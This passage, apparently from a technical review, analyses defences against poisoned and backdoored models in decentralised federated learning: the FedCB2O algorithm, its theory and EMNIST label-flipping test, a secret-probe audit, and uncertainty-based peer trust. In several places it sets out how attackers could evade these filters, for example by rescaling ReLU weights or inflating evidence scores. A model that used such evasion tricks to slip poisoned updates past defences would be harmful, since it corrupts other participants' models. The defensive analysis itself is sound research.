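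In the example, suppose the attackers send 1,000 copies of A, so that the agent has 1,004 models. If B and C are also selected, the copies have a combined weight of only about four millionths. But with $\beta = 0.6$ the agent keeps the 603 models with the lowest losses, and all of them are copies of A. A slack of 0.02 solves this problem, because the agent then also keeps any model whose loss is within 0.02 of the cut-off. This includes B and C, which receive practically all the weight.

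So the slack is essential to the result when attackers are present. In the paper without attackers, García Trillos and colleagues describe it as a proof device, and both papers recommend setting it to zero in practice. An agent that follows this advice has to choose a $\beta$ larger than the share of attackers who can beat the benign models on $L$, but the theorem requires a smaller $\beta$ as the attackers become more numerous. Combining the theorem's small $\beta$ with the simplified rule would let those attackers determine the selection. But using the slack makes the selection depend on the units of $L$, because the slack is a fixed amount of loss. It must also be small compared with properties of the loss that the agent does not know.

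### One target, and no good scores far away

The theorem makes assumptions about $L$, $G$ and the agents, some of which are harder to satisfy than others. The easier ones only rule out erratic functions. Near the target, for example, neither score may jump, and a model whose loss is close to the minimum must lie close to some member of $\Theta$.

The theorem requires a unique target, which neural networks never quite have, because reordering the units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, gives a different list of parameters but exactly the same outputs. A single layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million such orderings, all with the same $L$ and, if $G$ depends only on outputs, the same $G$. Averaging two of them generally produces a worse model. An exact minimiser may also not exist, because a model that classifies all of an agent's examples correctly can usually lower its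 cross-entropy further by becoming more confident. The filter may still work in practice, since agents that keep averaging their models may well stay near the same solution. But the theorem measures progress as distance to a single point, so it doesn't cover the case where there are many equivalent ones.

García Trillos and colleagues also assume that, among low-loss models, $G$ keeps growing with distance from the target at large distances. The earlier theorem for CB2O without attackers did not need this assumption. They add it because the agent averages parameters, so a model with a tiny weight can still move the average far from the target if its parameters are enormous. If $G$ keeps growing, the model's weight falls faster than its distance rises.

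This assumption fails for common networks if both scores depend only on a model's outputs. A ReLU unit, the type in the network that García Trillos and colleagues tested, passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. An attacker can therefore multiply all the parameters leading into one layer by 1,000 and divide the weights leading out of it by 1,000 without changing any output. If the attacker does this to a copy of a good benign model, the copy gets the same $L$ and $G$ as the original, but including it in the average would ruin the result. The theoretical version of CB2O limits the damage by discarding any model whose parameters lie outside a large ball. The simplified version drops this limit too, although checking the size of a model's parameters would take little computation.

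### Starting near the target, in an infinite crowd

The theorem assumes that some benign agents start arbitrarily close to the target. García Trillos and colleagues consider this hardly a restriction because the noise soon spreads agents everywhere, which is true of an infinite population. But the permitted $\beta$ is proportional to the share of agents that start near the target, and this share can be tiny. If the benign models start evenly spread over a ball around the target, and "near" means within half its radius, the share is $2^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For a model with only 100 parameters, this is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, and $\beta$ would have to be so small that keeping more than one model would require more than $10^{30}$ agents. Real networks have far more parameters. In practice, agents find good models by gradient descent on their own data, and the theorem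 gives no usable value for $\beta$.

Theorem 2.2 also assumes an infinite population, the mean-field limit, in which a smooth distribution replaces the individual agents. All agents see this whole distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover sparse networks or attackers who send different models to different neighbours. For ordinary consensus-based optimisation, which has only one objective, researchers have shown that a large finite group behaves much like the limit. García Trillos and colleagues left open whether this also holds for CB2O, where the selection makes the question harder. A model just above the cut-off gets no weight and a model just below it may get most of the weight, so a small change in the agents' models can make the consensus point jump. In the example with $\beta = 0.4$, the agent keeps A and B and moves towards B. If C's loss fell from 0.32 to 0.305, C would replace B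 and the agent would move towards C instead.

A finite group also limits how large $\alpha$ can be. In ordinary consensus-based optimisation, the bound on the error from having finitely many agents grows exponentially with $\alpha$. Increasing $\alpha$, the theorem's remedy against attackers, may therefore make the theorem less accurate for a real network. García Trillos and colleagues advise a compromise value.

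Later work has closed part of this gap. *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for Consensus-Based Optimization* (2025) proves that, for a single objective and under suitable conditions, a finite group of particles converges exponentially to a common point near the target. *Convergence of Consensus-Based Particle Methods for Nonconvex Bi-Level Optimization* (2026) addresses the bi-level case. It replaces the sharp cut-off with a soft one, proves convergence in the mean-field limit at a rate of the same form as in CB2O, and then proves a result in probability for finitely many particles. The constants depend on the dimension, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a defender cannot determine from this result alone how many agents are enough. The theorems also describe a single population that follows the method, and adding attackers to the finite case would require a further argument.

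The theorem makes two more assumptions that do not hold for FedCB2O in practice. The first is that every benign agent has the same loss $L$, whereas real agents have different data. García Trillos and colleagues say that the proof can be combined with the earlier analysis of FedCBO to cover several clusters of agents, with one loss shared within each cluster, but they leave smaller differences within a cluster to future work. The second is that the criterion $G$ is fixed, whereas the criterion in FedCB2O compares each received model with the agent's own model, which changes during training.

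### The margin in G

The most important assumption is that every low-loss model outside a small neighbourhood of the target has a worse value of $G$ than the target, by at least some fixed margin. The neighbourhood can be arbitrarily small, but the set of low-loss models then shrinks with it. The assumption therefore requires that $G$ already distinguish the target from any poisoned model that passes the selection.

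Exponential weighting turns this margin into a lower weight for the poisoned model. The table shows the weight that the poisoned model A would get in the example with $\beta = 0.6$ for different values of its criterion, with B's criterion fixed at 0.1.

| $G$ of model A | Margin by which B is better | Weight of A, $\alpha = 10$ | Weight of A, $\alpha = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.9 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
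| 0.3 | 0.2 | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 31% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 42% | 50% |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 55% | 92% |

As long as there is some margin, the defender can make the poisoned model's weight as small as they want by raising $\alpha$. A smaller margin requires a larger $\alpha$, and when the margin is the limiting factor, halving it doubles the $\alpha$ that the theorem requires. If there is no margin, no value of $\alpha$ helps, and if the poisoned model is slightly better on $G$, raising $\alpha$ gives the attacker almost complete control.

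The theorem covers attackers who behave in any way, but it assumes that no harmful model they could send scores well on both $L$ and $G$. Whether this holds depends on the criterion and the attack, and García Trillos and colleagues acknowledge that different attacks may call for different criteria. For instance, if an agent measures $G$ only on clean examples, a backdoored model can match a benign one on both scores, and the theorem then does not apply.

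The assumption is also stricter than a practical filter needs, because it separates one target from all other low-loss models, including benign ones. Two benign models with the same $L$ and $G$ but very different parameters violate it, just as a well-hidden poisoned model does, even though either benign model would serve the agent well. A filter needs a criterion that reliably gives poisoned models a worse score than benign ones, and the theorem assumes that such a criterion exists.

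## A class-by-class criterion: the FedCB2O algorithm and its test

A model trained on flipped labels has a high loss in one class, and an agent can see this if it looks at each class separately. In FedCB2O, the agent compares every received model with its own, class by class, and scores it on the class where it does worst by comparison. Let $L_{j,c}(\theta)$ be the class-wise loss of model $\theta$ on agent $j$'s validation examples of class $c$, and let $\theta_j$ be the agent's own current model. The criterion is

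$$G_j(\theta) = \max_c \bigl[L_{j,c}(\theta) - L_{j,c}(\theta_j)\bigr]$$

A score of 0.5 means that the received model's loss exceeds the agent's own by 0.5 in at least one class and by no more than that in any other. García Trillos and colleagues designed this criterion for label flipping. They describe it as a test of how similar the two models are, but it doesn't penalise a received model for being much better than the agent's own in some classes. A model that is better in every class has a negative score.

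The score takes hardly any extra computation, because the agent already runs each model on its validation data to find the average loss. But the agent needs labelled examples of every class it wants to protect.

### What the worst class reveals

The average loss dilutes damage to one class and lets good results in the others offset it, but the maximum does neither. The table reuses the example of 47 equally common classes and assumes that the agent's own model gives the correct label a probability of 80% in every class. Each weight is a percentage of the weight that an exact copy of that model would get, with $\alpha = 10$.

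| Received model, by probability of the correct label | Extra average loss | $G_j$ | Weight by average loss | Weight by $G_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but weak: 75% in every class | 0.065 | 0.065 | 52% | 52% |
| Poisoned: 4% in one class, 80% in the others | 0.064 | 3.0 | 53% | under 0.1% |
| Poisoned, more data: 4% in one class, 85.4% in the others | 0 | 3.0 | 100% | under 0.1% |
| Mildly poisoned: 49% in one class, 80% in the others | 0.010 | 0.49 | 90% | 0.7% |
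| Honest, one weak class: 60% in one class, 80% in the others | 0.006 | 0.29 | 94% | 6% |

The weak honest model and the poisoned one have almost the same average loss, but their values of $G_j$ differ by a factor of almost 50. Extra data no longer helps the attacker, and making the fault mild barely helps. To keep half the weight of a good model, his model must stay within 0.07 of the agent's own loss in every class. In this example, it would have to give the correct label a probability of at least 75%, so it wouldn't misclassify anything.

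As the last row of the table shows, an honest model that is mediocre in just one class loses nearly all its weight, although it would be useful in the other 46. Models from agents with little data will often have such a class. The weights therefore tend to concentrate on the few models without a weak class, and the agent doing the averaging benefits less from it.

If the agent did not subtract its own loss, the maximum would mostly pick out the hardest class, where even good models have a high loss. The drawback is that the agent cannot detect a fault in a class where its own model is just as bad, either because the agent lacks data or because its model is already poisoned.

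### One round of FedCB2O

Each benign agent goes through the same five steps in every round:

1. It trains its own model on its private data by gradient descent.
2. It chooses $M$ peers and downloads their models.
3. It measures the average loss of each downloaded model and updates its record $P_{ji}$ of the peer $i$ who sent it:
$$P_{ji} \leftarrow (1-\zeta)\,P_{ji} + \zeta\, e^{-\kappa L_j(\theta_i)}$$
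4. It scores each downloaded model on $G_j$ and computes the consensus point from the set $A$ of downloaded models:
$$m_j = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \theta_i\, e^{-\alpha G_j(\theta_i)}}{\sum_{i \in A} e^{-\alpha G_j(\theta_i)}}$$
5. It moves its own model towards that point:
$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \lambda\gamma\,(\theta_j - m_j)$$

Records start at zero, and the agent downloads from peers it has not tried until it has tried them all. With 99 peers and 20 downloads a round, this takes five rounds. After that, it picks its $M$ peers at random, with probabilities proportional to their records.

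The constant $\kappa$ sets how strongly an agent prefers peers with a low loss. At $\kappa = 2$, the value in the experiment, an agent is about 150 times as likely to pick a peer whose model has a loss of 0.5 as one whose model has a loss of 3, so it soon stops downloading from agents with a different kind of data. But the poisoned model in the example has an average loss only 0.064 higher than that of a good benign model, so the agent is still 88% as likely to pick it.

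The constant $\zeta$, set to 0.5 in the experiment, controls how quickly old results lose weight. The original FedCBO of Carrillo and colleagues did not discount old results in its running records, and the share of peers picked at random fell from half to a tenth over the first 40 rounds. FedCB2O reacts faster when a peer's model gets better or worse, but only if the agent downloads from that peer again. After one bad early result, the agent may not do so for a long time.

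The product $\lambda\gamma$ determines how far the agent moves toward the consensus point each round. With the published settings, $\lambda = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.004$, an agent that followed the algorithm exactly would move only 4% of the way. In the digit experiment, however, agents using FedCBO moved all the way to that point.

### From a cut-off to a sampling probability

To apply CB2O's cut-off on loss, an agent would have to download every model in the network each round. García Trillos and colleagues therefore replace the cut-off with a sampling probability based on past losses, in which $\kappa$ plays the role of $\beta$. Loss now affects only which models the agent downloads. A downloaded model's weight in the average depends only on $G_j$, so a model with a poor loss stays in the average if its $G_j$ is good.

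With an arbitrary criterion this would be risky. In the earlier example with five models, weights from $G$ alone put more than half the total on the model with the highest loss. The class-by-class criterion does not have this problem, because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. If $\pi_c$ is the share of the agent's validation examples in class $c$, then

$$L_j(\theta) - L_j(\theta_j) = \sum_c \pi_c \bigl[L_{j,c}(\theta) - L_{j,c}(\theta_j)\bigr] \le G_j(\theta)$$

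A model with a $G_j$ of 0.1 therefore has an average loss at most 0.1 above the agent's own. A low $G_j$ already implies a reasonable loss, so dropping the hard cut-off probably weakens security only slightly. For the same reason, $G_j$ does nearly all the filtering and the loss mainly reduces downloads, which makes FedCB2O less of a two-level method than its name suggests.

The other large departure from the theory is that $G_j$ changes with the agent's own model. Two agents can give the same received model different scores, and an agent's score for that model can change over time. If a peer's model has a loss of 0.8 in a class where the agent's own loss is 1.5, it is 0.7 better than the agent's model in that class. If the agent's loss later falls to 0.5, the same peer model is 0.3 worse. The filter is thus loose at first and tightens as the agent learns. An untrained model that guesses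 among 47 classes has a loss of 3.85 in every class, so even the poisoned model in the table, with a loss of 3.2 in its bad class, would look like an improvement. García Trillos and colleagues leave the analysis of a criterion that changes this way to future work.

Carrillo and colleagues also drop the random noise that lets agents explore in the theory, and rely instead on the randomness of training on small batches. This seems harmless, because in earlier work they cite, noise made no significant difference when training a network on MNIST.

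### Thirty attackers with half the data

García Trillos and colleagues tested FedCB2O on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 47 classes, 10 for digits and 37 for letters. They took 35,500 training images and 18,800 test images and made an upside-down copy of each. They gave the original images to one cluster of 50 agents and the upside-down images to another. Each cluster had 35 benign agents and 15 malicious ones.

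The malicious agents relabelled every capital O in their data as a zero and left the other classes alone. They made up 30% of each cluster but held 51% of its images, because each had 1,200 images and each benign agent had 500. Each benign agent set aside 100 of its images for validation, only about two per class, and trained on the other 400.

The attackers also had the advantage of knowing one another and, unlike the benign agents, knowing which cluster each agent belonged to. Each attacker downloaded models first from the 14 other attackers in its cluster, then from six benign agents there. It averaged all the models in proportion to the amount of training data. More than four fifths of that average came from other attackers, which preserved the fault, while the benign models helped the attackers to keep performing well on everything else.

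Each agent trained a small convolutional network for 150 rounds, with five passes over its data and 20 downloads in each round. García Trillos and colleagues repeated every run with three random seeds. They compared FedCB2O with FedCBO under the same attack, and with two ideal cases with no attack and only one cluster. Oracle Min excluded the malicious agents, while Oracle Max included them with correct labels. Both ideal cases used DFedAvgM, a decentralised form of ordinary federated averaging. The table gives the benign agents' average results on the test images, in per cent, with standard deviations.

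| | FedCBO | FedCB2O | Oracle Min | Oracle Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 84.26 ± 0.18 | 82.79 ± 0.14 | 82.75 ± 0.24 | 84.43 ± 0.09 |
| Accuracy on capital O | 40.23 ± 4.02 | 55.73 ± 2.94 | 63.53 ± 1.97 | 63.80 ± 1.76 |
| Attack success rate (O read as zero) | 55.23 ± 3.81 | 38.73 ± 3.42 | 31.08 ± 2.64 | 32.19 ± 1.93 |

### Two thirds of the damage undone

Capital O and zero look so similar that the models misclassified about 31% of Os as zeros even without an attack. The baseline for the attack success rate should therefore be 31%. Compared with Oracle Min, the attack raised this error rate by 24.2 percentage points under FedCBO and by 7.7 under FedCB2O, so the criterion removed 68% of the increase.

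The result for accuracy on capital O is nearly the same. FedCBO fell 23.3 points short of Oracle Min and FedCB2O 7.8 points, so the criterion closed 67% of the gap. But this is hardly independent evidence, because the models classified almost all the Os they got wrong as zeros. In every column of the table, the share of Os classified correctly and the share classified as zeros add up to between 94% and 96%.

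The improvement over FedCBO is convincing. García Trillos and colleagues gave FedCBO the new sampling method and the same validation split, so the two algorithms differed mainly in whether the weights came from $L$ or from $G_j$. The 16.5-point difference in attack success is also large compared with the standard deviations of 3 to 4 points. The exact share of the damage removed is less certain, because with only three runs the estimate of two thirds could easily be off by ten percentage points.

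García Trillos and colleagues call the results on the attacked class "comparable to the idealized baselines", which is a generous description of a 7.8-point shortfall. If the test set had the same number of images in every class, it contained 400 capital Os. The FedCB2O models would then have misclassified about 155 of them as zeros, compared with 124 for Oracle Min.

Part of the shortfall may, however, have causes other than poisoning. The agents in Oracle Min did not need a validation set, so they presumably trained on all 500 images, a quarter more than the agents using FedCB2O. FedCB2O also effectively averages fewer models, because $G_j$ gives little weight to honest models that perform poorly on one class. A run of FedCB2O without attackers would have shown how much of the gap is due to such differences, but García Trillos and colleagues do not report one.

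The choice of O and zero makes the result harder to generalise. The attack was easier than usual because it only had to change how models classified ambiguous characters, whereas making a model classify an A as a seven takes a much larger change. Filtering was harder because benign models also have a high loss on O, which narrows the gap between them and the poisoned ones. With a clearly distinct pair of classes, the attack might achieve less against either algorithm, and $G_j$ might detect more of it.

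### The price of excluding the attackers

FedCBO's overall accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than FedCB2O's despite the attack, so an agent that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the poisoned algorithm. Assuming all classes were equally common, FedCBO correctly classified 85.2% of the test images other than capital Os, and FedCB2O 83.4%. FedCB2O was about 1.8 points less accurate on the other classes but 15.5 points more accurate on capital Os. That trade-off is worthwhile if misreading an O does serious harm, but not if all errors matter equally.

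FedCB2O loses accuracy because an agent that excludes the attackers' models also loses what those models have learned from 18,000 images, nearly all correctly labelled. Its final accuracy was about the same as that of Oracle Min, which never had those images. A small part of FedCBO's advantage may be spurious, though, because a model that tends to classify ambiguous circles as zeros will also get more of the true zeros right, which raises its overall accuracy.

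The overall figures also show that both algorithms handled the two clusters. FedCBO came within 0.2 points of Oracle Max, where there were no upside-down characters. Loss-based sampling therefore seems to have led the agents to peers with the right kind of data, as it had in the digit experiment.

### Why agents kept downloading poisoned models

García Trillos and colleagues also recorded how often benign agents downloaded models from different peers and how much weight they gave those models. Under FedCBO, benign agents downloaded from malicious peers about as often as from benign ones in the same cluster and gave both nearly the same weight. Under FedCB2O, they gave malicious peers minimal weight but downloaded from them more often than from benign ones.

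This happened because the sampling records depend only on the average loss, which favoured the attackers, who had larger datasets. The agents rejected a malicious peer's model using $G_j$ in one round, then sampled the same peer again in the next because its record had improved.

Excluding the attackers made the imbalance worse. García Trillos and colleagues found that benign agents picked each other less often under FedCB2O than under FedCBO. The benign agents no longer learned from the attackers' data, so their models had higher losses, which lowered their records with one another.

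The rejected models do little direct harm, but they use up the download budget. An agent has 49 peers in its own cluster, 15 of them malicious. If it downloaded only from these peers, and equally often from each, about 6 of its 20 downloads each round would be poisoned, leaving 14 usable models. The agents in fact picked attackers more often than that, so they had fewer. A stronger attacker, with more data or more identities, could take up most of the budget even if $G_j$ rejected all its models.

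An obvious remedy would be to let a bad $G_j$ lower a peer's record too, but this could also stop the agent from visiting honest peers that are weak on one class and might improve later. García Trillos and colleagues did not test this remedy and chose instead to use the attackers' knowledge for a while.

### Switching the criterion on late

In this variant, the agents weight models by average loss, as in FedCBO, until round $T_G$, and by $G_j$ from then on. They first learn from all the others, including the attackers, and then exclude the attackers while the planted fault wears off. With $T_G = 0$, they use $G_j$ from the start, as in the main experiment. García Trillos and colleagues also tried three later starting rounds.

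| | $T_G = 0$ | $T_G = 20$ | $T_G = 30$ | $T_G = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 82.79 ± 0.14 | 83.68 ± 0.07 | 83.64 ± 0.05 | 83.76 ± 0.16 |
| Accuracy on capital O | 55.73 ± 2.94 | 55.98 ± 4.16 | 57.64 ± 1.83 | 56.87 ± 2.49 |
| Attack success rate | 38.73 ± 3.42 | 38.83 ± 4.68 | 37.31 ± 2.33 | 38.07 ± 2.96 |

A late start raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 1.0 points, closing more than half the gap to Oracle Max, without visibly worsening results on capital O. García Trillos and colleagues recommend $T_G = 30$ as the best balance, but the results give little support for preferring any one late start, because the three differ on capital O by less than most of the standard deviations.

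The late start worked a little surprisingly well. By round 30 the agents had been averaging in poisoned models for some time, so the models they used as a reference for $G_j$ were probably already worse at recognising O. They still recovered, probably because each agent kept training on its own correctly labelled Os five times per round, and the attackers' share of each average no longer outweighed this training once the criterion was on. This explanation fits Pan and Tang's contagion model, in which a planted behaviour fades when nobody renews it.

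At some point it must be too late to switch, because agents that waited until the end would just be running FedCBO, which had an attack success rate of 55%. The latest switch in the experiment left 110 of the 150 rounds for recovery, and García Trillos and colleagues did not look for the point where recovery fails. An agent cannot easily find that point during training either, because it has no information about which class is under attack or whether there is an attack at all. Until it recovers, the agent also has a poisoned model, which matters if it uses the model while it trains.

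### Missing rivals and missing attacks

The experiment does not compare FedCB2O with any competing defence. FedCBO was not designed to withstand attackers, and the two oracles did not face any. Median, Krum, UBAR and BALANCE had all appeared by then and could have been tested on the same data. Their performance is hard to predict, because Fang and colleagues found that the ranking of such rules can change completely with the type of attack and the distribution of the data.

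The experiment also lacks a useful comparison with agents that train alone, which other agents' poisoned models cannot affect. FedCB2O would very likely have higher overall accuracy than these agents, as FedCBO did in the digit experiment. However, FedCB2O reached only 56% on capital O, and an agent training alone with ten or so correctly labelled Os might not do worse.

The attack hardly varied either, with one source class, one target class and one proportion of attackers. The attackers trained on flipped labels in the ordinary way and did nothing to lower their score on $G_j$. Every agent could download from every other, and benign agents within a cluster drew their images at random from the same pool. The result is good evidence that a criterion built for label flipping reduces the effect of simple label flipping under these conditions. It provides little evidence about backdoors, sparse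 networks or benign agents who have hardly any examples of some classes.

García Trillos and colleagues published the work in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in June 2025, and as of October 2026 no independent replication seems to have appeared. The paper says that FedCBO used a different $\alpha$ from FedCB2O because it performed better that way, but gives the value as 10 for both. Anyone attempting a replication will need to resolve this inconsistency first, and the public code may show which value each algorithm used.

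## Other robustness criteria: response to perturbation, uncertainty and fairness

FedCB2O's criterion tests a received model on each class separately, so it catches a model that misreads capital Os. An agent cannot catch a backdoor this way, because it has no examples that contain the trigger. The agent may also care about harm that does not show up in any single class, such as a model treating one group of people worse than another. Other designs therefore measure how a received model reacts to artificial inputs, how confident its predictions are, or how it treats different groups. Any of these measures could serve as the robustness criterion $G$, although none of the designs below uses one in a strict bi-level problem.

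### Testing a model on nonsense

Pan and Tang assume an attacker who knows the defence and trains his model to pass it, for instance by adding the model's distance from benign models to the loss he minimises. In March 2026 they proposed an active audit, in which an agent runs each neighbour's model on inputs it keeps secret. The audit uses three measures, which need only forward passes through the model.

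For the stochastic entropy anomaly, the auditor feeds the model meaningless inputs and looks for confident answers. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability the model gives to class $k$ of $K$ on input $x$, and $p_{\max}(x)$ the largest of these. The spread of the probabilities is their entropy, $H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x) \ln p_k(x)$, which is zero for a model certain of one class and $\ln K$ for a model that finds all classes equally likely. The score is the worst result over all the probes:

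$$\rho_{\text{SEA}} = \max_x \; p_{\max}(x)\left(1 - \frac{H(x)}{\ln K}\right)$$

With ten classes, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0, and one that gives 90% to a single class scores 0.69. The idea is that a backdoor has to be strong enough to override the rest of the input, so even an input that only vaguely resembles the trigger will push the model towards the target class. A benign model should favour no class. The image probes are a checkerboard of extreme pixel values, random noise, and a shift of whole colour channels, plus the negative of each. The text probes are random words, one word repeated, and two words alternating.

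The argument for the benign model is weaker than the one for the backdoor. Pan and Tang assume that nonsense inputs produce internal features that average zero, so no class gains from them. But features from a ReLU layer are never negative, and ordinary networks are often confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. The secrecy is also only partial, because the checkerboard and the colour shift are fixed patterns that anyone can read about.

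The second measure is for an attacker who has trained his model to be unsure about random noise. Pan and Tang argue that such a model must switch abruptly between its normal behaviour and its forced uncertainty, so that a small disturbance changes its predictions a lot. The auditor takes one input, adds random noise to the model's internal features $B$ times, and compares the predictions with and without noise. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart:

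$$\rho_{\text{RS}} = \exp\left(-\frac{\kappa}{B}\sum_{m=1}^{B} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P^{(m)}_{\text{noisy}}\bigr)\right)$$

With $\kappa = 5$, the value used for text, an average divergence of 0.02 gives a score of 0.90, and one of 0.5 gives 0.08. In the image experiment, the starting input can be random noise. This makes the test convenient, but noise is far from real data, and the argument is about abrupt changes near real data.

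Activation kurtosis is meant to detect backdoors that depend on a few neurons. If a trigger is faint, a few neurons must have very large weights for it to change the prediction, and those neurons will also respond unusually strongly to clean inputs. The auditor therefore runs 16 clean examples through the model and computes the kurtosis of one layer's activations, which is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their variance. Kurtosis is about 3 for a bell-shaped distribution. In a layer of 100 neurons, it is 98 if only one is active but 8 if ten are equally active, so an attacker can lower the score by spreading the backdoor across more neurons.

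None of the three measures needs labels, and only the last needs real data. This gives them a considerable advantage over class-wise losses when an agent has two examples per class.

### How auditors compare neighbours and remember the results

The auditor does not know what values a benign model should have, so it compares its neighbours with one another. For each measure it takes the median over the audited neighbours, and divides each neighbour's distance from it by the median of all those distances:

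$$Z_j = \frac{|\rho_j - \text{median}(\rho)|}{\text{MAD}(\rho)}$$

Suppose five neighbours score 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.70. The median is 0.13 and the median distance from it is 0.02, so the last neighbour has a $Z$ of 28.5. With the mean and standard deviation instead, its $Z$ would be only 2.0, because the outlier inflates both. Unlike CB2O, this method requires a majority of neighbours to be benign. Pan and Tang ensure this in their experiments by keeping malicious agents below half of every auditor's neighbourhood.

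The auditor adds up the three values of $Z$, turns the sum into a reward $r_j$, and updates a trust record $Q_j$ that starts at 0.5:

$$r_j = e^{-(Z_j^{\text{SEA}} + Z_j^{\text{RS}} + Z_j^{\text{AK}})}, \qquad Q_j \leftarrow (1-\zeta)\,Q_j + \zeta\, r_j$$

It discards any audited model whose sender has a record of 0.4 or less. It then samples 80% of the remaining models, favouring senders with high records, and averages the sampled models with equal weights.

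Taken literally, the rule would soon reject most benign neighbours with these numbers. At least half of the neighbours have a $Z$ of 1 or more on any one measure, by the definition of the median distance. A neighbour with a $Z$ of 1 on all three earns a reward of $e^{-3}$, or 0.05. If $\zeta$ were 0.1, three such audits would bring its record below 0.4. The good accuracy in the experiments suggests that most benign neighbours were not rejected, perhaps because $\zeta$ was very small over the 15 rounds or the code scales the values differently. Anyone who wants to reuse the rule should check the value of $\zeta$ and the scaling.

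The record also decides whom to audit next. In FedCB2O, agents went on downloading poisoned models because their records reflected only the average loss. Here the record comes from the audit itself, so a suspicious neighbour becomes a less likely choice. To avoid writing off an honest neighbour for good, the auditor adds a bonus that grows the longer it leaves that neighbour alone:

$$U_j = Q_j + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{N_j}}$$

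$N_j$ is the number of audits of neighbour $j$ and $n$ is the total for all neighbours, with older audits given less weight in both. The experiments hardly test this part of the design, because auditors examined 90% of their neighbours in every round.

### Four auditors among twenty agents

Auditing takes time, so Pan and Tang gave the task to only 4 of 20 agents, placed where they had many neighbours or linked different parts of the network. The other 16 gave half the weight to their own model, 45% to neighbouring auditors, and 5% to the rest. These 16 agents therefore need to know which agents are auditors and trust them.

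The attackers trained backdoors into two kinds of model. One sorted sentences from medical abstracts into five classes, and its trigger was a small disturbance of a word's internal representation. The other recognised 43 kinds of traffic sign, and its trigger was a bright patch of 4 × 4 pixels. The attackers also disguised the direction and size of their parameter changes. The table shows accuracy and attack success rate, in per cent, with 30% of agents malicious. In the hub network, a few agents have most of the links, while in the regular network, all agents have the same number. FLAME is a defence that looks for malicious models by clustering.

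| Defence | Text, hubs | Text, regular | Signs, hubs | Signs, regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.1 / 59.4 | 70.3 / 75.4 | 78.7 / 59.9 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 71.5 / 46.1 | 72.2 / 40.3 | 78.3 / 26.9 | 78.8 / 22.1 |
| FLAME | 62.1 / 12.1 | 62.3 / 7.1 | 73.7 / 9.9 | 72.8 / 13.7 |
| Audit, auditors placed at random | 69.1 / 28.8 | 70.1 / 26.9 | 84.2 / 12.7 | 85.8 / 11.1 |
| Audit, auditors placed deliberately | 70.7 / 9.9 | 68.8 / 19.3 | 85.0 / 4.1 | 85.7 / 5.0 |

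The audit did best on traffic signs, where it had the lowest attack success and almost the highest accuracy. On text in the regular network, FLAME stopped more attacks but lost six points of accuracy. Over three runs, the audit's success rates had standard deviations of 3 to 8 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

These results are for all three measures combined, so they do not show which was responsible for them. On text, the results also depended heavily on where the auditors were placed. The traffic-sign probes used pixel values of ±3, which may have been unusually close to the trigger's value of 4. The attackers tried to evade rules based on distance and direction rather than the audit, so the claim that secret probes make evasion practically impossible still needs to be tested.

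### Uncertainty as a sign that a model has seen other data

*Evidential Trust-Aware Model Personalization in Decentralized Federated Learning for Wearable IoT* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya, 2025) assesses how well a received model's training covered the agent's kind of data. The design, MURMURA, is meant to help smartwatches and similar devices find peers with compatible data, not to stop attackers. A model may be uncertain about an example because the example is ambiguous, even after training on many similar ones, or because its training data contained nothing like it. MURMURA relies on this distinction, since only the second kind of uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, indicates that the peer's data differ from the agent's.

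An ordinary classifier cannot separate the two, because it returns only probabilities. In MURMURA, every agent trains an evidential network, which returns an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each class. The epistemic uncertainty on one example is

$$u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e_k}$$

Suppose there are six activities. A model with no evidence for any of them has an uncertainty of 1. A model with 27 units of evidence for walking and 27 for climbing stairs has an uncertainty of 0.1, although its evidence favours neither. The agent keeps the second model and drops the first.

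Rangwala and colleagues report that MURMURA's performance fell by 0.9% on three sensor datasets when the data went from uniform to heterogeneous, compared with 19.3% for the baseline. This is good evidence for using uncertainty to choose peers, but choosing peers is easier than detecting attackers, because an honest peer has no reason to disguise its uncertainty.

An extension from August 2026 faces attackers directly. Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries*, consider devices that move around, so that their neighbours keep changing. An agent runs each received model on its own validation examples and combines the accuracy $a$ with the average uncertainty $\bar u$ into a compatibility score:

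$$s = (1-\bar u)\,(w\,a + 1 - w)$$

The constant $w$ sets how much accuracy counts in the score. If $\bar u$ exceeds a threshold $\tau_u$, the agent also multiplies the score by $e^{-(\bar u - \tau_u)}$. The agent admits the model only if the resulting score is at least 60% of its own model's score.

The table gives an example with six equally common classes, $w = 0.5$ and $\tau_u = 0.3$. The agent's own model scores 0.88, so other models need at least 0.53.

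| Received model | Accuracy | Uncertainty | Score | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, similar data | 90% | 0.15 | 0.81 | yes |
| Honest, different data | 79% | 0.50 | 0.37 | no |
| Poisoned, one class always wrong | 79% | 0.10 | 0.81 | yes |

The honest model trained on different data and the poisoned model are equally accurate, but the score rejects the honest one. A model trained on many source-class examples with flipped labels has plenty of evidence for the wrong answer, so its uncertainty is as low as a good model's.

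The uncertainty is also an output of the model under examination, which the attacker built. If he multiplies all the model's evidence by ten, an uncertainty of 0.5 falls to 0.09 and the model still predicts the same classes. The accuracy in the score is harder to fake, because the agent checks it against its own labels.

### What the topology-learning experiment tested

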